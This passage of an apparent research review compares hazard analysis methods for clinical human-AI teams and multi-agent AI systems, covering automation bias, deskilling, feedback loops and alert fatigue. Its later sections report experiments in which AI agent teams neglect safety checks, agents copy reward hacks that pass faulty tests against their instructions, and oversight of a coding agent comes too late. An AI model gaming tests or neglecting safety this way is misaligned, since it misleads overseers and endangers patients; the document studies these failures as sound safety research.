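Differences between methods mean little if two teams using the same method also produce very different lists. Shebl and colleagues studied two English teams, from different hospitals in the same NHS trust, that carried out an FMEA on the same two antibiotics. Both teams divided the process into five similar steps and each listed 50 failures, but only 17 failures were on both lists.

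Together, the teams found 83 different failures, and each missed 33 that the other found. The overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many failures both missed. The second team listed 17 of the first team's 50 failures, or 34%. If the teams worked independently and every failure was equally easy to think of, the second team's 50 failures would also be about 34% of all the failures there were to find. The total would then be about 147, of which both teams missed about 64. Some failures are more obvious than others, which increases the overlap and makes this estimate too low. Differences between the hospitals could reduce the overlap and make it too high.

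Shebl and colleagues later sent the results to other clinicians. Only three replied, but one, a consultant, noticed that the teams had left out failures to check for allergies or record the patient's weight and age.

The STPA and FMEA lists for the collision avoidance system shared 11 of 30 entries, or 37%. The two hospital teams shared 17 of 83, or 20%, even though they used the same method. Since teams using the same method can differ this much, a lead of one or three hazards could easily come from the analysts. These figures do not show that the choice of team matters more than the choice of method, because the systems and the matching rules were different.

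Systems-based methods have a similar problem. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (2022) compared STPA with EAST-BL, which examines broken links in teamwork, and Net-HARMS, which examines risks across a network of tasks. It tested reliability, meaning whether analysts got consistent results when they repeated an analysis, and validity, meaning how well their results matched a reference set. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had weak to moderate reliability and validity.

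The study drew on signal detection theory, which separates correct findings from false alarms. Suppose a reference list contains 20 risks. One analyst lists 40 risks and another lists 20, and each list includes 12 from the reference list. Both analysts have found 60% of the reference risks, but the first has given the hospital 28 false alarms to read through and the second only 8.

A false alarm may still be a real risk that the reference list omits. In Dallat and Salmon's *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, experts reviewed the false alarms from a test of Net-HARMS and judged that some could be credible. Individual participants performed poorly, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled the participants' analyses.

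Pooling several analysts' findings makes it more likely that a hazard will be found. If each analyst has a 30% chance of finding a particular hazard, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five analysts working independently will find it. The benefit will be smaller if the analysts all have the same training and overlook the same things. Pooling also increases the number of false alarms. If each of the five has a 10% chance of raising a particular false alarm, there is a 41% chance that it will be on the combined list, so a hospital that pools analyses needs time to review the results.

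Results from accident investigation are similar. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, by Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, compared three methods, including CAST, the accident investigation method based on STAMP, and found no meaningful differences in how consistently analysts reproduced their own results. Salmon's *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics* lists the lack of evidence on reliability and validity among the field's long-standing problems.

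### More hazards or more important ones?

A method could find more hazards, different ones or those that matter most, or it could lead to changes that reduce harm. Researchers have tested the first two most often. STPA often produces the longest list of hazards, but the length of the list also depends on the analysts' experience, the time available and the unit of counting. There is better evidence that methods find different hazards, since the STPA and FMEA of the collision avoidance system each missed hazards that the other found.

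Some of those missed hazards were serious. Sulaman rated seven of the 11 hazards found only with STPA as catastrophic. One of the eight found only with FMEA, the component-based method, was that the car might fail to switch from automatic to manual braking. Beer gave it a risk priority number of 80, the highest in the analysis. For a human-AI team, a failed handover to the driver is an especially important hazard to find. But these ratings are the analysts' own predictions, and they used different scales.

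Real events are a better guide to which hazards matter. EPRI's blind test used one, and Shebl and colleagues compared the hospital teams' lists with reported incidents, but each study tested only one method this way. Researchers could extend this approach by choosing several systems with known accidents, randomly assigning methods to teams who have not heard of the accidents, and recording false alarms as well as correct answers. The teams would need equal time and similar experience with their methods.

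None of these studies measured whether the choice of method led to fewer injuries. A trial that measured this would have to be large. If 2% of patients on the insulin pump had severe low blood sugar, and a better analysis could halve that figure, researchers would need about 2,300 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need many hospitals, because all the patients in one hospital would depend on the same analysis, and one good team could make its method look better than it is.

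## Which hazards appear only after clinicians start using the AI?

Each analysis compared so far described a system at one moment, and several of those systems did not exist yet. But a human-AI team changes once it starts working. Clinicians learn how far to trust the AI and get less practice working without it. They also develop their own ways of handling its alerts, and their treatment decisions alter the data later used to train the model.

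Most of the evidence on these changes comes from trials and hospital records, not from hazard analyses. We therefore infer what FMEA, STPA and FRAM would have contributed from how each method works.

### Relying on wrong advice

Automation bias has the most experimental evidence. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial from mid-2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional help from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included critically evaluating AI output. Half received the model's recommendations unaltered, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% in the unaltered group and 73.3% in the group given errors, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. About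 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The second group's score includes three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they occurred. But every participant had access to AI, so the trial cannot show whether bad advice is worse than no advice.

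In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians from nine US states to choose treatments for acute respiratory failure in cases based on real patient records. Each clinician worked through three cases alone, then six with an AI that estimated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. For the conditions the AI got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time alone and 50% with the AI. The unaided cases always came first, so tiredness or practice could account for part of the difference.

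The researchers also tested a safeguard, this time with random assignment. For one group, the system withheld predictions that were likely to be wrong and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. Accuracy was 55%, between the other two figures. Unnecessary treatment fell back to about the unaided level, but clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% when they worked alone. Some may have treated a withheld prediction as a negative result, although all of them had confirmed in advance that it did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, an advantage the safeguard would not have in a hospital.

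Doctors can also make the same mistake as an AI without relying on it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors carried out 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, randomly assigned to be with or without an AI assistant. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in about 56% of cases if the doctor could see the suggestion, and in 39% if the assistant ran hidden in the background. The difference was not statistically significant.

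The 39% is the more useful figure for a hazard analysis. It suggests that doctors and the AI find some of the same cases hard, so their errors would not be independent even without automation bias. The assistant did help overall. Doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with it and 62% without it. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

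Experiments like these include far more errors than a good clinical tool would make. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

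In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists read 658 cases with and without a real AI tool, four weeks apart. With the AI, their accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7% and the median time per diagnosis fell by 18.3%. They also agreed with one another more often, although people who follow the same AI will agree even where it is wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology study, found automation bias at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make it more common, but may have made the resulting errors worse.

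*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, reports that wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies. How much harm this does depends on how often the advice is wrong, and a tool that is rarely wrong can still be well worth having. The trials don't establish whether clinicians who have seen hundreds of correct suggestions in a row still check as carefully as they did in the first week.

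Clinicians can be partly protected from automation bias. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average assessment of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. Such a rating can work only if the other models detect the error, and a planted error may be easier to detect than a mistake that all the models share.

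An FMEA team would ask how the step "the clinician reviews the AI's advice" could fail, and would have to score how likely someone is to notice the failure. An STPA team would ask what the clinician believes about the AI, including what they take a missing prediction to mean. That question points fairly directly to the undertreatment in the study by Jabbour and colleagues. A FRAM team would ask when a review is thorough, when it is only a glance, and what else the clinician is dealing with at the time. To answer any of these questions, a hospital needs to test its own clinicians on cases with known diagnoses, using errors the AI actually makes.

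Analysts can identify over-reliance as a hazard before clinicians start using the AI. Hagiwara and colleagues listed it at the start of their STPA of computer-aided diagnosis, when the interface was only a prototype, but they had no figure for how often it would occur.

### Losing skill

Clinicians still need to be able to work without the AI, for example when it is switched off or when they have to judge whether it is wrong. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. After that, the date of a patient's examination determined whether the software was on. The researchers compared only the examinations done without AI, in the three months before the introduction and the three months after it.

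The measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 endoscopists were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI, so a heavier workload could explain the decline. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, adds that the study does not report how long endoscopists spent looking and that the patients in the two periods differed. Patients in the second period were slightly younger,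 which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. However, the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

A later trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The measure was the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

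| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7 endoscopists) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6 endoscopists) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the increase among inexperienced endoscopists while they had the AI was statistically significant. The trial is weaker evidence against skill loss than these results suggest. The confidence interval for the experienced group includes both a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%, and a fall to 23% would be nearly as large as the one in the Polish study. In the inexperienced group, three of the seven endoscopists did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

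Both studies may also be right, because they measured different things. The Polish endoscopists alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear after endoscopists stop using AI. An earlier eye-tracking study found that people's eyes travel less across the screen when software marks the polyps for them, which may explain the effect. If so, "skill loss" is partly a change of habit, but it could still lead to worse examinations for patients who come on days without AI.

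Other evidence is more favourable. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, although they caution that endoscopists may improve over such a long period anyway. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that using AI early in training was associated with better independent performance later, but they studied only six endoscopists.

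If unaided performance does fall, the decline also distorts the usual measure of the AI's benefit. Suppose endoscopists find adenomas in 28% of patients before the AI is introduced, and afterwards in 30% on days with it and 22% on days without it. Comparing the two kinds of day would suggest that the AI adds 8 percentage points, but detection has risen by only 2 points on AI days and has fallen by 6 on the others. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that a similar distortion may have affected earlier trials, but Zhou considers this hard to support without knowing whether the unaided endoscopists in each trial had used AI before.

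An FMEA could include the failure "the endoscopist misses a polyp while the AI is off", but the team would score its frequency based on clinicians' current skills. STPA analysts would ask how a controller who seldom acts keeps an accurate process model. For the insulin pump, they would ask how a nurse who no longer sets the rate would know what rate to set when she takes over. FRAM analysts usually hold staff competence constant, so they would have to choose to vary it. Analysts would need repeated measurements of clinicians' unaided performance, ideally compared with that of colleagues who have never used the AI.

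People foresaw deskilling before anyone measured it. The SAM project recommended training to preserve clinicians' core skills even though its fully autonomous pump did not exist. Budzyń and colleagues found guidelines and reviews that warned of deskilling in colonoscopy, but no earlier study that tested for it.

### Predictions that change their own data

A model that predicts patients' outcomes can change those outcomes by influencing treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically that such a model can harm patients while its measured accuracy improves.

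One example is radiotherapy to relieve symptoms in patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to treat fewer of these patients, so it reserves the therapy for those a model predicts will live longest. The model predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who benefit.

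To illustrate the effect with hypothetical numbers, suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. In the slow group, 60% survive six months with or without treatment. In the fast group, 40% survive six months with treatment and 20% without.

| | Everyone treated | Only the slow group treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow group | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors, fast group | 40 | 20 |
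| All survivors | 100 | 80 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rises because the new policy worsens outcomes in the fast group, which the model had already predicted would do badly. The hospital's monitoring therefore makes the model look better, even though twenty more patients have died.

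A model can also look less accurate because using it helped patients. If a hospital gives an effective treatment to patients at high risk, fewer of them have the predicted event. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work through eight combinations of outcome, previous treatment policy and change in AUC. The AUC rises in four and falls in four, and each group contains two harmful and two beneficial outcomes. The change in AUC therefore does not show whether the model helped or harmed patients unless the hospital also knows whom it treated before. Their proof assumes that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one and that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature. Real policies are more complicated, but that gives no reason to expect accuracy to be a better guide.

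Retraining can turn a successful model into a hazard. Suppose that 30% of a certain group of patients have a serious event if nobody treats them early. The model alerts staff when it estimates a risk above 15%, and early treatment reduces the risk to 10%. Staff respond to every alert, and each year the vendor retrains the model on the previous year's patients:

| Year | Estimated risk | Alerts | Event rate | Events per 1,000 patients |
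|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Yes | 10% | 100 |
| 2 | 10% | No | 30% | 300 |
| 3 | 30% | Yes | 10% | 100 |
| 4 | 10% | No | 30% | 300 |

In year 2, the model correctly reproduces the event rate in its data, but that rate comes from patients who received treatment because of the alerts. Without alerts, patients do not receive the treatment, and 200 more of them have the event.

Using more data only delays the problem. If the vendor retrains on all the data, starting with one year of untreated patients, the alerts last three years. By then the average rate is (30 + 10 + 10 + 10) / 4 = 15%, which is no longer above the threshold.

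The more reliably staff follow the alerts, the more likely the alerts are to stop. If staff respond to 70% of alerts, the event rate is 16% and the alerts continue. If they respond to 80%, the rate is 14% and the retrained model stops alerting. If they respond to only half, the rate stays at 20%, which is also the average over the good and bad years in the table.

One remedy is to train the model to estimate the risk without treatment. That requires data on similar patients who were not treated, and a hospital that responds to every alert collects none while the model is in use. If staff ignore some alerts, they probably do so for patients who look well, and those patients' event rate would underestimate the untreated risk of the others. The hospital can still use data from before the alerts began, but these become less relevant as patients and treatments change.

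People can similarly learn the wrong lesson from outcomes. In the experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly labelled some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Physicians gave these patients more doses and then judged the drug more effective for them, so their own experience seemed to confirm the AI's mistake.

An FMEA team could list "no alert for a high-risk patient" as a failure mode, but would find this cause only if its process map included retraining, which is not a step in patient care. If STPA analysts included the vendor's data team in the control structure, they would rightly ask what feedback the people who update the model receive, and whether it distinguishes a patient who was never at risk from one whom treatment saved. A FRAM model would show the loop once someone had added retraining as a function, because treatment affects the outcome data, which are an Input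 to retraining. All three methods would need records linking each alert to the subsequent treatment and outcome.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues identified the general hazard mathematically, without using any of these methods. The scope of some clinical analyses described earlier would have excluded it. Hagiwara and colleagues left out data quality, and the team that studied the Synchrony radiotherapy system treated the vendor's algorithms as black boxes.

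### Too many alerts

The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients every 15 minutes and alerts staff if the score is high enough. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using its second version, according to the vendor. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested that version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. To compare the sites, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model would identify 60% of sepsis cases.

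At that threshold, between 13% and 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis, an improvement on the first version's 7% to 14%. The figure was lowest at the University of Michigan, where about 41 of every 1,000 patients developed sepsis. The model would have flagged about 25 of them, along with roughly 160 patients who did not have it.

A higher AUC did not always mean a smaller share of false alerts. The model's AUC was 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University, but a flagged patient was more likely to have sepsis in Oregon (26% against 20%), where sepsis was more common. The score threshold that identified 60% of cases ranged from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected.

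The burden looks heavier if every score is counted separately, which may be how a nurse receiving repeated alerts experiences it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* describes another test of the same model, in which 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis. Counted score by score, there were about 24 false alerts for each true one. Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals silence repeat alerts, and they modelled a rule that does so for eight hours after the first. This would reduce the number of alerts, but a patient who deteriorates in the fifth hour would not trigger a new one.

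There is less evidence on how staff respond. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* reports that many trainees find sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful, but this does not show what they do when an alert appears. It is reasonable to expect workarounds (unofficial ways of getting past an obstacle). For example, a doctor might close alerts unread or order a blood test mainly to make an alert go away.

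That second workaround would also contaminate the data. Wong and colleagues took the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture as a sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis, and reported that the model was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of them. The alerts were live at the time, so some of those orders may have been responses to the model. Training may also be affected, because every site had used the first version's alerts before adapting the second version to its own past patients. If those patients came from that period, the earlier model had already influenced their outcomes. The influence may have been small, since the rate of sepsis did not change noticeably when the new version replaced the old.

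FMEA handles false alerts poorly. Each one does little harm, so it gets a low severity score, and the table has no place to record that a hundred of them make clinicians more likely to miss a true alert. STPA analysts would start with a clinician not responding to a true alert and ask why, and a long run of false alerts is an obvious cause. FRAM is the best of the three for finding workarounds, because its analysts would ask how staff deal with alerts on a busy shift. The hospital needs alert counts from its own patients, response times from its logs, and someone on the ward to watch what people do.

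The FRAM analysis of the English surgical unit comes closest to identifying such a hazard early. It linked unnecessary calls for help to weaker responses before the unit had any AI prediction tool.

### What has to wait until the AI is in use

A hospital can answer part of the question about alerts before staff receive any, by running the model silently for a few months and counting how often it would have interrupted them. It can also measure how much its own clinicians rely on the AI by testing them in a simulator with the version it plans to buy. Both results describe the team as it stands, though they will go out of date and the silent run will not reveal workarounds.

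Skill loss and data feedback are different because a one-off analysis of any kind can identify them but cannot determine their size. The evidence does not exist until the team has worked together for some time. The arithmetic of the retraining example shows that alerts can change the training data in a way that stops later alerts. Whether this happens in a particular hospital depends on how staff respond and what the vendor does with the data. A hospital could avoid the loop by never retraining the model, but it would then have to monitor the ageing model for other errors.

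There is no such alternative for skill loss, and the hospital has to measure how well its endoscopists perform without the AI. The Polish centres could detect a decline only because they still did some colonoscopies without AI. A hospital that uses the software for every patient will have no unaided examinations to compare, and may not find out how its endoscopists perform without it until the system fails.

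## What changes when AI agents work in teams?

In the clinical studies, the AI had a fixed job, such as marking polyps or estimating the risk of sepsis, and clinicians knew when to expect its output. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses the steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools, such as a shared calendar or a program that runs code. Analysts cannot list these steps on a process map in advance, because the agent chooses them as it works and may choose differently next time.

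Agents can also message one another and build on one another's work. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues give the example of a company where one agent processes new employees, another sets up their computer access and a third arranges their pay. They warn that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) examined 385 faults from 40 software projects and found that even in single agents, failures rarely stayed within one component.

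An organisation can run hundreds of copies of the same model and easily have them check each other's work, but these checks are less independent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. Multiplying their error rates would therefore underestimate the risk of them failing together, as it does when a clinician and an AI find the same cases hard.

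The vendor can also replace the model. The team's structure, tools and instructions stay the same, but every agent's behaviour may change overnight.

Three experiments published in October and November 2026 measured how teams of agents behave. People set the tasks but took no part in the work, so the results are evidence about the machine side of a human-AI team.

### When nobody checks the whole

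In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. In some runs, one agent did all the work. In others, a project manager agent divided it among eight coding agents, which could not message one another. The agents worked from 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers tested each finished program on another 100, including 28 sepsis cases.

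Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed sepsis case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but they could not do both. Catching 27 of the 28 cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, while an average of $1,000 would pay for treating only 14 people. The experiment therefore measured how the agents traded safety against cost.

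Teams generally traded away more safety than single agents did. A second task, building a program that recommends news articles, gave the same result, with safety measured by how little misinformation the program recommended. The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams scored on safety:

| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
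| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12 to 17 |

A gap of 59 points means missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. If an organisation had replaced Sonnet 4.6 with the more capable Mythos Preview, its sepsis team would have gone from almost no gap to the largest one. The organisation could not have predicted this from the recommender results, because Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task.

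The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group each leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program and less likely to fix a danger they found. Across all models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. When the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The explanation was weaker for the recommender, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

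Several obvious remedies did not reliably close the gap on the sepsis task. These included having agents review one another's work (sometimes with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system), making every agent personally responsible for safety, and requiring agents to report concerns to the manager. Making one coding agent the safety lead, with the authority to change any part of the program, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification, which the manager produced before dividing up the work. The specification did little to increase testing, and seems to have helped by making the agents more cautious.

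The study is limited because it used only Claude models, and because the AI model that classified the agents' behaviour knew how each run had turned out, which could have influenced its judgement. A hospital would test a finished program before using it, and a test on 100 patients would have revealed the missed cases. The danger is greater when nobody tests the work as a whole, or when staff assume that nine agents must have checked it.

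Testing each agent alone would have given false reassurance here. An FMEA team could have listed "nobody tests the whole program" as a failure mode, but people who work through eight modules one by one can easily overlook a step that belongs to none of them, much as the English hospital teams overlooked omitted doses. The FMEA team would probably have recommended more review, which did not work.

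STPA leads to the problem more directly, because analysts would ask which controller ensures that the program catches sepsis. However, they might well have given that duty to the manager at the top of the diagram, and a version of that remedy also failed. FRAM analysts would ask how agents usually treat problems outside their own task. Staying within the task is normally good behaviour, so it would not appear on a list of failures. All three methods could have suggested remedies, but finding out which remedy worked took about 30 runs of each version with each model.

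### How cheating spreads

Agents can also learn bad behavior from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each working session of a model as one agent.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could therefore pass the faulty test only by breaking the rule.

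Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of members' submissions, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents whose instructions left it out.

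After a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Suppose a team has 16 agents, each with a 7% chance of cheating. On average, about one will cheat, and there is a 69% chance that at least one does. If the system accepts that cheat and the whole team sees it, nearly all the agents may cheat in the next round. Averaged over many such teams, the number of cheaters would rise from about one to about ten.

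Rejecting a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted anything. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record was unlabelled, compared with 82% when it was labelled as accepted.

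Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. After three rounds, the share of agents who cheated on the first problem reached 30% when the planted honest agents stayed silent and 12% when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

On the networks' second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, cheating did carry over to a new problem within a single conversation. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those who started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference mostly disappeared (39% against 32%). Starting agents afresh between tasks may limit the spread, although a shared record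 could bring the cheat back.

About 80% of the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a model's good record in one setting may not hold in another. Every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted, so the results do not show how often cheating would start or spread in other work, such as filling in patients' records.

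A test of lone agents would have produced the 7% figure and missed the spread. An FMEA could make the problem look even smaller. The reviewer caught almost every cheat, so analysts would rate the failure as easy to detect and give it a low priority. The FMEA table has no column for how a detected cheat affects the next agent that reads about it.

STPA analysts would probably identify the automated check as a problem, because accepting forbidden code is an unsafe control action. They might then ask what the other agents conclude from the word "accepted". But the agents in the record do not control one another, and STPA represents influence without control poorly. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) had already warned in *From Silos to Systems* that describing relationships as control and feedback leaves out much of collaborative decision-making and social influence. They applied STPA to a sepsis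 alert for premature babies, an insulin-dosing algorithm and image generators, and found that its steps needed few changes for AI, but none of their cases involved agents.

FRAM suits this problem better. One agent's submission is the Output of its work and a Resource for the next agent, so the same link passes on both good ideas and cheats. Analysts could find that link before the team starts work, but they could not know that 94% of agents would copy what they saw.

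### One agent for everyone, or one each?

A hospital or clinic might give each staff member a personal agent. In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara and colleagues compared this arrangement with a single agent that serves everyone. They tested five models in 77 scenarios where users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a software release deadline. Teams of personal agents did worse than the single agent in all four settings, although the size of the gap varied and the teams sometimes did better, depending on the model.

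In the clinic, agents at different desks took calls and booked appointments. They had to get urgent patients seen in time and rebook anyone they moved to make room. One patient was a 77-year-old man on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. His dentist had just prescribed an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect, so he needed a blood test that day. In one version of the scenario, he explained all this himself. In the other, he only asked to move next week's test, while his daughter mentioned the antibiotic to another desk during a call about her own inhaler.

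The table shows how many of 4,180 urgent patients the teams failed to see in time:

| Model | All the facts in one call | Facts split between calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 996 (24%) | 1,034 (25%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 545 (13%) | 2,297 (55%) |

Missing information explains only part of this. When the facts were split, a patient sometimes did not get the appointment they needed even though one agent had all the facts before the last action on that patient. This was the case in 57% of Opus 5's failures and 38% of Sonnet 5's.

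The comparison somewhat favours the single agent, because the researchers isolated the effect of coordination by choosing clinic scenarios in which a single Sonnet 5 agent could succeed 80% of the time. The results show that teams can fail at work one agent can manage, but not how often that would happen in a real clinic, where the calls might overwhelm a single agent.

Timing was a major problem in the group orders and bookings. In one type of scenario, a user needed to eat early because of a medication schedule. Someone sent the user's request to the booking agent in 94% to 99% of completed cases, but the agent received it before acting in only 47% to 67%. Agents that received it before acting honoured it in 56% to 68% of cases, compared with 19% to 36% for the others.

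The researchers tested several remedies by rerunning cases that had failed. Without any remedy, 45.5% of the cases with Opus 5 and 30.3% with Sonnet 5 succeeded on the rerun by chance. Success rates were about the same when only a lead agent could complete the booking. They rose to 73.1% and 62.3% when the platform blocked the booking until the agent had read its messages. A lead had helped with the sepsis program, where nobody took responsibility for the whole, but a lead that hasn't read its messages can make the same mistake as any other agent.

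Analysts could have foreseen this result more easily than any other in the three experiments. An FMEA team could list "the agent books before reading its messages" as a failure mode. In STPA, late feedback is a standard explanation for an unsafe control action, and in FRAM, having read the messages could be a Precondition of booking. The case of the patient on warfarin is harder to foresee, because an FMEA map of his appointment would not include his daughter's call about an inhaler. STPA analysts would ask what a desk needs to know to recognise an urgent patient, and might include new medicines in the answer. FRAM analysts who watched receptionists at work would be the most likely to notice that relatives mention important facts in passing.

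### People who work with a coding agent

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) included people in their analysis. They examined a typical AI company whose software engineers use a coding agent with oversight from a safety and security team. The main loss they considered was people losing control of the company's code and computer systems.

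The researchers used STPA, FRAM and System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a relative of STPA that looks for gaps in an early description of a system. They wrote the description themselves, using published safety frameworks, company reports and laws.

STECA identified about 50 incomplete or inconsistent items in the documents. Many were duties with no named owner. For example, the documents did not state who assesses catastrophic risks, who reports incidents to regulators, or who updates the rules for what the agent may do. They also named someone who could allow wider use of a model early, but nobody with the matching power to restrict it. The companies may have assigned these duties internally, but an outsider cannot verify that.

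STPA identified interventions that come too late. For example, a supervisor may rightly decide to stop an agent, but approval takes so long that the harm is already done. Or a warning may wait in a queue before anyone sees it. Nobody has broken a rule in either case, and another approval step would lengthen the delay.

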